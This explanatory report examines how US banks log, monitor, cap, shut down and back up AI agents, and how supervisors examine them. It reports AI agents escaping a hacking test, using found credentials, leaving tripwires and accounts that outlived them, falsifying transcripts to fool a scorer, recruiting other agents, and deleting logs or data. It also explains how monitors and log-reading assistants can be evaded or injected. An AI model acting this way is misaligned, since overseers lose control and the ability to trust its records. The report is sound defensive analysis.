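In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's log lists three emails with attachments and passes every cryptographic check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Investigators can't tell which happened until another record identifies the sender. If the agent had its own account, they could at least rule out legitimate use by a colleague.

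Approvals also need a record kept outside the agent's software. One of the checks Reuters describes is whether a person approved what an agent did. If the agent's own software writes "approved by the loan officer", that entry doesn't prove the officer approved anything. A better record comes from a separate approval system and identifies the exact document and recipient, so that nobody can reuse an approval for one email to justify another. Even that record doesn't show whether the officer read the document before approving it.

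The gateway also records only what passes through it, so a complete record depends on network barriers that keep agents from reaching the database by other routes.

### How banks are protecting their records

One of Reuters' sources says banks are keeping records out of agents' reach. The News International, which does not say how many sources it has, reports that banks are separating activity records and critical security controls more firmly from agents, to stop the agents from altering evidence of their actions. Separating the security controls matters because an agent that could switch off the gateway's logging could hide its actions without altering the log.

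The July events gave banks a reason to keep records their agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues judged that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, always on a small scale and, in the cases they saw, to mislead an automated scorer rather than people. But a false entry can also mislead a human investigator, and a bank that used a program to grade its agents from their own logs might give them a similar incentive to falsify entries.

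An agent can also destroy evidence because someone asks it to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs software updates. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments with "no write access to logs".

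Banks should probably stop agents from reading the monitoring records as well. OpenAI's agents tried hard to learn how a test was scored, and an agent that could read earlier alarms might work out what triggers them.

A repair can erase evidence too, as OpenAI's rebuild of its package server did in early July. Before rebuilding a machine, a bank should copy any files that agents have left on it.

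### What to watch for

A record helps prevent harm only if a person or program checks it in time. Four of Reuters' sources say banks are getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. The News International quotes Naresh Raheja, the former bank supervisor, on why banks can't catch everything before launch: "agents can exhibit behaviors after deployment that were not identified during testing and validation". He rightly contrasted agents with traditional models. A credit-scoring model can give a bad score in an unfamiliar situation, but it can't respond by trying a different system.

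A monitor follows each run as it happens. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists the information a monitor can use: the user's inputs, the model's decisions, tool requests and their results, confirmations, retrieved evidence and the agent's stored memory. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to log every change to its identity or privileges.

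Deciding what counts as unusual is harder. An agent can take different actions in response to identical requests, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding data changes. The loan-file agent might open six documents for one application and 40 for the next, and both could be right. If the bank sets the alarm at 30 documents, it will often go off when the agent is correctly handling a complicated application.

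Some actions should raise an alarm regardless of what is normal for the agent. The loan-file agent never has a good reason to request a stored password or connect to the payment system, so a single attempt is enough to trigger one. The bank can also check the order of actions. *Agents as Software* points out that an action that is valid in itself can be unsafe if the agent can take it too early. For example, the agent may mark a file as complete only after it has opened the tax return.

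Refused requests are also worth monitoring. The agent that attacked OpenAI's package server in May did so after failing to open the files it needed. If an agent at the bank is refused and then sends requests to a system it has never used, the bank would have good reason to investigate, even if each request seemed harmless. JPMorgan Chase notes that authorised actions can combine into an outcome nobody intended, which a monitor that judges each action alone would miss.

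For everything else, the bank has to compare the agent with its own past behaviour, preferably on similar files. That comparison becomes unreliable when the AI company updates the model. It is also poor at detecting an agent that uses someone else's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not notice such an agent until something clearly abnormal happens.

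A more ambitious approach is to look inside the model before it acts. In October, Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* that the UK bank had a research system that "reads the mind" of agents and flags when they are about to do something risky. The bank could then step in before any harm was done. But this is research at a British bank, so it is little evidence of what US banks use day to day.

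Banks also have few shared standards to follow. A March report by NIST (2026), based on three workshops and a literature review, sets out gaps and open questions in monitoring AI after deployment and records repeated calls for more guidance.

### An invented calculation of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

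| Actions in a day | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 500 | About 99,490 | 99,990 |

The bank gets about 509 alarms a day, of which nine are real, or fewer than one in 50. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes about 85 hours, which is a seven-hour day for 12 people doing nothing else. Because the agents also run at weekends, the bank would need about 17 employees working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays. The monitor would still miss one harmful action a day.

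If staff spent only two minutes on each alarm, the work would fall to 17 hours. But analysts who see about 55 false alarms for every real one may start to close alarms out of habit, and they may need more than two minutes to recognise a harmful action by a capable agent.

Catching 99% of the harmful actions would find about one more a day but would not reduce the workload, because the monitor would still raise 500 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would leave about 50, which two people could handle. The bank could also monitor fewer actions. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 actions change a file or send something, and all ten harmful ones are among them, the original monitor would raise about 25 false alarms. But the bank would no longer notice an agent reading the records of borrowers unrelated to its task.

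The calculation probably overstates the number of cases because it treats every action separately. One faulty run may set off 20 alarms that an analyst can handle together.

### Who responds

Alarms normally go to a security operations centre, where analysts deal with attacks from outside. The analysts can recognise a stolen password but may not know whether a loan file needed a guarantor's records. To find out, they need the employee responsible for the agent, or somebody in the lending department who is on duty when the alarm sounds.

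AI can do part of the monitoring. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) describes an assistant built by security engineers at Exeter Finance, a car-loan company, and Tyson Foods, neither of which is a bank. It summarised alarms and gathered evidence for analysts, but could not act without human approval. By the engineers' own figures, threats took 36% less time to detect and 22% less time to respond to, and false positives fell by 16 percentage points. When the engineers let the model make decisions or act on alarms, it created new incidents.

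An assistant that reads logs also reads any text outsiders have put in them. If the log stores the text of a bank statement, an instruction hidden there could cause the assistant to describe the alarm as harmless. The risk is greater if the assistant and the loan-file agent use the same model, because the same manipulation would probably work on both.

Better detection achieves little without a clear rule about who can stop the agents and when. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after an alert in late June. On 19 July, they began stopping the agents more than five and a half hours after an alert.

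### A new store of customer data

Recording everything an agent does creates a privacy problem. A complete log of the loan-file agent's work would contain every applicant's tax returns, debts and account numbers, and might contain any password the agent came across. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent systems already attract attackers because they gather so much sensitive information, and a full log would be a second copy of it.

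The usual reply is to record less. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check a stated rule in the outside record, and limiting who can read them and how long the bank keeps them. To check that the agent opened only the right applicant's documents, the bank needs the application number and the document's reference number and fingerprint, but not the applicant's income. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* accepts that stronger evidence means keeping more data for longer, and suggests reserving the strongest protection for the records an audit would depend on.

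This reply works well for questions the bank can foresee but less well for unexpected ones. If an instruction hidden in a bank statement misled the agent, investigators would need the text the agent read, which can't be recovered from a fingerprint. The bank could keep the full text encrypted for a short period, perhaps 30 days, and require two people's approval to open it. Investigators who started after that period would not have the text. The bank could keep the short entries for years. Storing the two separately also lets the bank delete a customer's documents without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only their fingerprints.

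## Limits on work, shutdown and backup processes

An activity record helps a bank repair the damage an agent has done, but the longer the agent runs, the more there is to repair. Banks are reportedly limiting how long agents run and how much they do, reviewing kill switches, and testing backup processes for doing an agent's work while it is off. Reuters has only one source for the time limits and the backups. These measures depend on one another, because a bank that can't do the work without its agent will hesitate to switch it off, and a longer delay makes the limits more important.

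### How a cap limits the damage

Suppose the invented bank has the loan-file agent rework a backlog of old files overnight, and a fault makes it leave debts out of every summary. Without a cap, the agent keeps damaging files until the bank notices the fault and stops the agent. At an invented rate of 40 files a minute, a 35-minute delay damages 1,400 files. If the bank caps each session at 200 files, the agent stops after five minutes and at most 200 files need repair, however slowly the bank reacts.

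That result holds only if the agent cannot start a new session. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows the damage after 35 minutes under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Damaged files |
|---|---|
| No cap | 1,400 |
| 200 files a session, and only a person can start another | 200 |
| 200 files a session, but the next session starts automatically | 1,400 |
| 200 files a session, with five copies running | 1,000 |
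| 15 minutes a session, and only a person can start another | 600 |

The time limit gives weaker protection than the file cap because the damage it allows depends on the agent's speed. A new model that works three times as fast could damage 1,800 files in 15 minutes.

An agent could stay under a file cap and still copy the whole customer database while working on one file. The bank would need separate caps on records read, messages sent and, for some agents, money moved. The gateway also has to keep the counts, because an agent that can reset its own counter can exceed its cap.

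The damage a faulty program does depends on how fast it acts and how long it runs. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old test program, which made millions of mistaken trades. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or almost $10 million a minute. Sultan Meghji, a consultant and former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, cited the case in American Banker's June article on kill switches to illustrate what an agent could do in debt collection or lending.

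Caps work less well against faults that are hard to notice. If a loan officer checks ten of the 200 summaries before starting the next session, a fault in every file will be obvious. The check would miss a fault in one file in five about 11% of the time, and a fault in one file in 100 about 90% of the time. The agent would then carry on, 200 files at a time, until someone noticed. Meghji considers the worst case to be an agent that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months.

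### Why long runs are riskier

A time limit may also make misbehaviour less likely. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a hacking task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

If the loan-file agent normally takes two minutes and is still looking for a tax return after 20, it is probably stuck. A five-minute limit would return the file to the officer before the agent tried a saved password. This works only if the bank treats "could not finish" as an acceptable result, because restarting the agent on the same impossible file gives it another chance to misbehave.

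Limits on individual agents might not contain a group of agents that pass work to one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose, and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. A bank that splits one job among several agents should therefore cap the total work on the job as well as each agent's work.

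### What a kill switch has to do

The kill switches that The News International describes would both disconnect an agent and find any processes it had created. For the loan-file agent, that would probably involve these steps:

1. Block new sessions, so that the software that launches the agent can't replace the copies staff are stopping.
2. Stop every running copy.
3. Withdraw the agent's credentials and any others it has used, and cut its machines off from the network.
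4. Search every system the agent could reach for programs, scheduled jobs and accounts it has left behind.
5. Find unfinished work, and either complete it or undo it.

The shutdown switch has to work from outside the agent, because the agent processes a stop message like any other input and may misread or ignore it.

Leftovers are hard to find because a program can keep running after the agent that created it has stopped. For example, the loan-file agent might fail to open a document at midnight and schedule a script to try again every hour. If staff stop the agent at one o'clock, the script still runs at two, under the account the agent used to schedule it. In July, agents at OpenAI set up automated "trip-wires" that sent information about the scorer back to the message board after the agent that built them had stopped.

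In the first hours of 20 July, during a clean-up that had begun the day before, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that the models had started and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. An administrator account that an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July remained until 00:55 UTC on 20 July, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the tests.

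Copies of the model were also hard to find. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running with little traffic and shut it down. A bank could also miss a copy if one department had set up its own version of the loan-file agent. Duffus and May (2026) write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that many banks can't produce a current list of where they use AI, ranked by risk.

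Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause errors. If staff stop the loan-file agent after it has written a summary but before it has listed the missing documents, an officer may think the file is complete. The bank can avoid this by having the case system accept either all of the agent's changes to a file or none of them. If somebody restarts an agent that was making a payment, it may send the same payment again. A unique reference number for each payment lets the payment system refuse the duplicate.

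When a vendor runs the agent, the bank can cut its own connection but can't search the vendor's servers. Duffus and May point out that the vendor often holds the power to take such a system offline, and that older software contracts typically don't give the bank that power. The bank employee responsible for shutting down the agent may therefore be unable to do it.

### Deciding when to stop

OpenAI could have stopped its agents well before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

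The advice is easier to understand because the test was meant to produce hacking, so a hacking alert seemed to have an innocent explanation. But the agents were attacking the company's package server as well as their assigned targets. They had gained administrator access to the server the evening before, and on 29 June they began running their own code on it.

The server went down on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

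Stopping the test in June might have prevented the outage, but not necessarily the break-in. The research model had already been trained while agents had access to the earlier message board, and the new flaw would still have existed. The decision to restart probably mattered more. OpenAI had closed the route the agents used, but its response leaders had not understood the importance of the message board that on-call staff had found in June. A bank's rule for restarting an agent should require somebody to explain why the agent misbehaved, as well as how it got through.

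At the hypothetical rate of 40 files a minute, the loan-file agent could damage 13,200 files during a delay of five and a half hours, like OpenAI's on 19 July.

OpenAI has since changed its rule and now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they are paged and can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type of task or agent, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

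Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop, whereas in June a plausible explanation was enough to continue. The rule could still allow an hour of activity, or 2,400 files at the hypothetical rate, so a bank with the same rule would also need a cap on activity.

A bank that gets hundreds of false alarms a day can't apply such a rule to every alarm. It could reserve automatic pauses for actions that are never legitimate, such as the loan-file agent asking for a stored password, and let an analyst judge the rest. Duffus and May recommend naming one person who can take a system offline, because committees tend to stall when speed matters. That person also needs a deputy for nights and holidays. It would make sense to let any analyst on duty pause the loan-file agent but require the head of lending to approve a restart, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a needless delay in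 stopping the agent.

### How many banks have a kill switch?

The 72% in the headline of American Banker's June article comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and advice to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. Their employers ranged from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to institutions with more than $50 billion. Wolters Kluwer asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?"

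About 34% chose "model kill-switch protocols" and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The others chose putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks. The headline figure is the sum of the first two groups.

The survey therefore doesn't establish that 72% of banks lack kill switches, or even that 34% do. A banker whose employer has a good kill switch could still choose the kill-switch answer if the bank is better at everything else, and one whose employer has none could choose reporting instead. Several of the 230 respondents may also work for the same bank. In a press release in May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which is a stronger claim than the survey question supports.

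This question didn't ask why banks were unprepared, and the reasons in American Banker's article come from people who advise banks. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer and Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, think banks are introducing AI faster than they are building controls for it. Meghji says more specifically that most institutions have not defined abnormal behaviour, so nobody would know when to use the switch. This fits OpenAI's experience in June, when staff had found the activity but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

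Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reported in October on research by Salt Security, a security company. This newer figure is even less useful for judging banks because it isn't specifically about them and refers to interrupting agents automatically, a stricter test than having a switch that staff can use. Wolters Kluwer describes its index as quarterly, so a later edition could show whether the July events changed bankers' answers.

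### Doing the work without the agent

Banks are reportedly testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, including money-laundering checks. The reports don't describe the backups. Duffus and May list the main options as manual work, fallback rules, a reduced service or another system. The table suggests how these options might apply.

| Work | How long it can wait | Possible backup | Likely weakness |
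|---|---|---|---|
| Loan processing | Days | Staff assemble files by hand | Too few people still know how |
| Fraud detection | Seconds, for instant payments | An older model or fixed rules | Criminals may have adapted to it |
| Financial-crime reviews | Often days, within legal deadlines | Staff review the riskiest cases first | The other cases pile up |

Employees can assemble loan files by hand as a backup, but only if the bank has enough of them. Suppose the invented bank receives 120 applications a day and each file takes 45 minutes to assemble by hand. That is 90 hours of work a day, or about 13 people working seven-hour days. If only four employees still do this work, they can finish about 37 files a day, so the backlog grows by 83 a day and reaches 830 after two working weeks.

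The bank may have enough staff to take over the agent's work but find that they lack the skill. Loan officers who have spent two years reading the agent's summaries may not remember which documents a partnership has to provide, and new officers may never have learned. The bank could switch the agent off for one afternoon a month to give staff regular practice and to test the kill switch. Chabria argues that a kill switch a bank has not tested in production "isn't a control".

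A second agent is a quicker backup than human staff, but it should run on a different model so that it is less likely to share the first agent's fault.

### When stopping may do more harm

Switching off a faulty fraud-detection agent could cost customers more than leaving it running. Meghji similarly says that in payments, fraud screening and debt collection, taking AI offline without a fallback is itself an operational incident.

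Whether a bank should switch off a faulty fraud-prevention agent depends on whether its backup would stop more fraud than the agent still does. Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals attempt $30,000 of fraud an hour and the agent normally stops 80% of it, so the bank and its customers lose $6,000 an hour. A fault then cuts the agent's success rate to 40%, and losses rise to $18,000 an hour. If the bank switches the agent off and has no backup, losses rise to $30,000, so the faulty agent is much better than no protection. But if the bank has older rules that stop 50% of fraud, it should switch to them, because losses would fall to $15,000.

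A bank has to keep its backup for fraud detection up to date. Wolters Kluwer's index warns that a fraud model can get materially worse within months because criminals adapt to it. For example, backup rules that stopped 50% of fraud when the bank last used them may now stop only 20%, so switching to them would be a mistake. The bank could run the rules on the same payments as the agent, without letting the rules block anything, and compare the results each week.

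This arithmetic applies only if the agent has just become less accurate. If it has started using an employee's password or releasing payments it should hold, its past success rate is a poor guide to what it could do next. The potential loss is then much larger than a few hours of extra fraud, and the bank should probably stop the agent even if the backup process is poor.

The bank may be able to limit an agent without shutting it down completely. Meghji recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then requiring a person's approval, and only then stopping it completely. If a fraud agent behaves oddly, the bank could stop it from releasing or freezing payments but let it continue to score them. Staff would decide on the largest payments, and the older rules would handle the rest. This would not be enough if the agent had obtained credentials the bank didn't know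 about, because the restrictions would apply only to the access on the bank's list.

Criminals might also try to trigger the switch. If they learned that a hidden instruction in a payment message made the bank shut down its fraud agent, they could send that message before moving stolen money. A bank that pauses its fraud agent automatically should therefore start the backup at the same moment, and perhaps hold unusually large payments until a person has reviewed them.

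## What bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors were asking about kill switches and backup plans before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They asked mostly in private, during examinations, and had no rule written for AI agents.

### How supervision works

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, including the main banks of JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. The Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the other state-chartered banks. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

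These agencies issue binding rules and nonbinding guidance on good practice. Much of their influence comes from examinations, in which examiners read a bank's documents, question its staff and test its controls. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. A bank therefore has reason to prepare a good answer even when an examiner only asks for information. The findings are confidential, so outsiders learn about them mainly from unnamed sources.

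### Questions before and after July

*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June Reuters story in the Daily Record, cites three sources who said the OCC and the Fed were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending and sanctions screening. All three said supervisors were interested in human oversight, kill switches and who had the authority to intervene.

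A central concern was that an AI system might do or access more than the bank intended, or infer data it was not supposed to have. For example, the invented bank's loan-file agent might infer from a borrower's payments to a clinic that the borrower was ill, without opening a medical record. Examiners also asked about contingency plans for failures. The questions were about AI in general, though, and it isn't clear from the story how many were about agents.

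By October, regulators were asking more pointed questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about advanced models and asking whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The article mentions the Hugging Face break-in as background, but not as the regulators' stated reason. The OCC issued a framework for examiners in November, and its executive summary doesn't mention the break-in.

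The measures that Reuters reported on 23 November may be partly a response to supervisors, as well as to the OpenAI incidents. Limits on access, kill switches, checks on human approval and backup processes all correspond to questions that examiners were asking in June. Detecting agents that log in as employees does not correspond to those questions, and looks more like a response to the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found. Examiners had probably already shown banks which controls they would have to explain, and the break-in made the work urgent. This is an inference from timing, however, and banks could have wanted controls such as kill switches without examiners asking about them.

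### Model risk management and its gap

Banks have long checked the models they rely on through a process called model risk management. Bank supervisors define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score. The risk is that the estimate is wrong or that someone uses it for an unsuitable purpose.

The table applies the main steps to a credit-scoring model and to the loan-file agent.

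| Step | Credit-scoring model | Loan-file agent |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | The bank chooses past loans to build the model from and tests it on others | The bank writes the instructions and connects the tools, but a vendor trained the model |
| Checking the design | People who didn't build the model check that its logic makes sense | They can check the permissions but can't fully trace why the model chooses a step |
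| Checking the outcomes | The bank compares predicted defaults with actual ones | A correct file doesn't show how the agent got the documents |
| Monitoring | Staff look for a loss of accuracy, which is often gradual | Behaviour can change overnight when the vendor updates the model |
| Governance | The bank lists each model, its owner and its approved uses | A new tool can change the risk even if the model stays the same |

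Checking outcomes is probably the part of the routine that works least well for agents. If a credit model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 350 of them default, the bank can measure the error and correct the model. But if the loan-file agent used an officer's saved password to complete a file, a check of its results would still pass the file. JPMorgan Chase therefore recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's tools and memory, and examining important intermediate steps. It lists an agent querying more databases than its task requires as one warning sign.

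The guidance in force in late 2026 leaves this problem to the banks. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC issued it on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the loan-file agent consulted a credit-scoring model, the guidance would cover that model but not the agent.

Although the guidance excludes agents, under the same footnote a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, according to *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by Roval AI, a company that sells AI products. In American Banker, one commentator stresses that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves, while another argues that the agencies excluded it because the technology was changing too fast for any fixed framework.

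The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will criticise a bank only if weak risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law (KPMG, 2026). The agencies said in April that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, which they can do before deciding whether to write rules.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

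On 4 November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The document calls all AI "super intelligence", a term the OCC adopted after an executive order.

The OCC (2026) tells examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the loan-file agent would need closer attention if the bank let it release the loan money, even if nothing else changed.

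*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out what a bank may document before it launches an agent, including what the agent is and is not for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it may use, and when a person should review or suspend it. After launch, monitoring may have to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

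The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent as it acts and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer who sees a summary of the agent's activity only at the end of the day lacks that practical ability, because the agent has already changed the files.

Approval in advance can also fail if people stop reading what they approve. JPMorgan Chase suggests reviewing patterns of approvals and overrides to detect rubber-stamping. For example, an officer who approves 300 summaries in a row at four seconds each is probably providing very little oversight, even though the bank has a record of each approval.

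The OCC presents all of this as considerations for examiners, and the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Banks will probably study it anyway because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it shows what examiners may consider. The framework came out less than three weeks before the Reuters story, so it can't be the reason for controls that banks had been working on since the summer.

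### When the model belongs to a vendor

A bank that answers for an in-house agent also has to manage the company that supplies the model. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC set out how in joint guidance in 2023, which follows a relationship with a supplier from start to finish. For the loan-file agent, the stages would look roughly like this:

1. The bank decides whether the work is suitable for an outside model and what could go wrong.
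2. It investigates the vendor, including its security, its finances and its tests of the model.
3. It negotiates a contract that covers access to information, notice of incidents and updates, and the use of subcontractors.
4. It monitors the vendor for as long as the contract lasts.
5. It plans how to leave, for example by checking that the agent also works with another company's model.

In June, examiners were asking whether vendors and their subcontractors met the same standards as the bank. One of Reuters' sources said examiners also asked how a bank would leave a vendor whose system had a safety breach. Leaving quickly would be hard if all of the bank's agents used that vendor's model, because the bank would have to retest every agent on a new model.

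A standard contract clause on incidents might have helped banks little in July. OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, so a clause requiring notice of confirmed break-ins would have warned a bank only about a day sooner. A duty to report serious misbehaviour in internal tests could have warned the bank much earlier, because OpenAI's staff knew in late June that agents were misusing the package server. But that duty would have had to cover research models that the bank didn't use, and an AI company might well refuse to share such findings with every customer.

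### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

International guidance leaves similar room for judgement. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a consultation report with 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. They cover governance, the management of AI from development to use, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The report defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals (TechInformed, 2026).

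The FSB (2026) did not intend the practices as an international standard. It also said it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier (the most capable) models, although some would help. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, chaired the committee responsible, which may explain why the approach resembles the American one.

JPMorgan Chase's response supported the flexible approach and listed eight practices for governing agents. In one, the bank suggests assessing whether an agent that can't safely finish its task can recognise the problem, avoid repeated attempts, and stop in a controlled way or hand the work to a person. In the July events, OpenAI's agents did nearly the opposite when they faced impossible tasks.

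The bank also proposed that policymakers expect companies that supply AI agents to maintain minimum controls and give customers enough information. It argued that a bank may be unable to test and oversee an outside company's agent properly without that company's cooperation.

This request is partly self-interested, since it would shift some of the work to vendors while JPMorgan Chase asked for "illustrative practices, rather than fixed technical requirements" for itself. But the difference is reasonable, because the bank can decide what its agents may open but can't inspect how OpenAI trained a model. Even a transparent vendor can't disclose problems it hasn't noticed, as with some of the cheating in OpenAI's training.

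The FSB published its final report on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it kept the 12 practices voluntary and added material on agents, transparency and outside suppliers. The FSB report includes a case study of a large life insurer. In testing, the insurer found that people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The case is useful because it comes from a financial company, but unlike OpenAI's agents, these had been manipulated.

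### Do agents need rules of their own?

Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now. The best argument for this view is speed. The agencies took 15 years to replace their guidance on model risk, while the OCC went from excluding agents in April to giving examiners a framework for them in less than seven months. Reuters' sources in June also worried that formal guidance could soon be out of date. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Bowman favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses, which would be difficult under a single detailed rule covering every agent.

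State attorneys general want Congress to go the other way, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The weakness of principles is that they depend on examiners who can press a bank. In August, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and matters requiring attention, which the OCC said would focus supervision on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. If examiners have to wait until a weak control threatens serious harm, an agent may cause that harm before they can act.

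The July events give some support to each side. A technical rule that tests must have no direct internet connection would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's agents got out through a package server. A general principle of "appropriate containment" might not have prevented it either, since OpenAI evidently thought its containment was good enough to restart the tests. A more useful rule would require banks to prove a result, for example by stopping all copies of an agent within 30 minutes in an unannounced drill. OpenAI would not have met that standard on 19 July. The rule would also let each bank choose its own technology.

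Specific rules would probably help most in banks' dealings with AI vendors. An examiner can tell a small bank to ask its AI vendor for test results, but a bank with a standard contract has little power to get them. JPMorgan Chase can probably negotiate for much of what it wants, so smaller banks may have more to gain than JPMorgan from the minimum standards JPMorgan proposed.

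## What the restrictions cost the banks

Controls on agents take up staff time and delay the savings that banks bought the agents for. One of Reuters' sources also described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models after the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, banks are missing out on any improvements in the newest models.

### Looking for a chill

The claim is only about which models banks use and when they approve them. A bank could spend more on AI and launch more agents while still using a model from the spring. Direct evidence would be a list of each bank's models and their approval dates, but banks rarely publish this. Delayed launches, smaller budgets and cautious executives would be indirect evidence.

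Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's chief technology and information officer, comes closest among named executives to supporting the claim. According to *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026), he was already conservative about agents that act on their own before the rogue-agent incidents, and felt that the incidents had proved him right. But his caution was about autonomy, not new models. That same summer, his bank gave more than 18,000 customer service representatives an AI agent called EricaAssist, which guides them during calls and has cut the average call by nearly a minute.

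Other banks kept expanding their use of agents. Citigroup's chief information officer told Kell in September, "We encourage active experimentation, because we have guardrails". Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management described a move towards several agents working together across the firm's systems. *Agentic slowdown* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) reports that in early August Capital One had 10,000 engineers enrolled in a month-long programme on coding with agents.

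Spending doesn't show a slowdown either, though it is a poor test. Bank of America budgets about $14 billion a year for technology, including more than $4 billion for AI and other new initiatives, but companies usually set annual budgets in advance. JPMorgan Chase's expenses rose 12% in the third quarter, partly because of technology, according to eNCA's *Big US banks report strong earnings and stay bullish on AI* (2026). That figure also includes pay and marketing. Bankers said that month that public worries about AI had not noticeably slowed the boom, but they meant the data centres and deals that banks finance.

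Evident, a research company that tracks AI at 50 large banks worldwide, found that agents fell from about 30% of new AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second. The second quarter ended before the July break-in, so the drop was not a response to it. The first quarter was also unusually high, since the share was only 15% in late 2025, by Evident's count. Total launches rose by 45% to 93 in the second quarter, according to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026), so the number of new agents fell only from about 20 to about 16.

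Mousavizadeh and Ayles, who run Evident, think the share fell largely because banks were giving agents bigger jobs, and agents for those jobs take longer to build. Wells Fargo, for example, has to break a mortgage process of roughly 1,100 steps into tasks whose results are easy to check. Banks' talk about agents was also growing faster than their use of them. Mousavizadeh and Ayles's newsletter *'Agentflation'* (2026) compared how often 15 US banks discussed agents on earnings calls with the share of their AI tools that were agents, and found that the gap had roughly doubled in a year. It was published five days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

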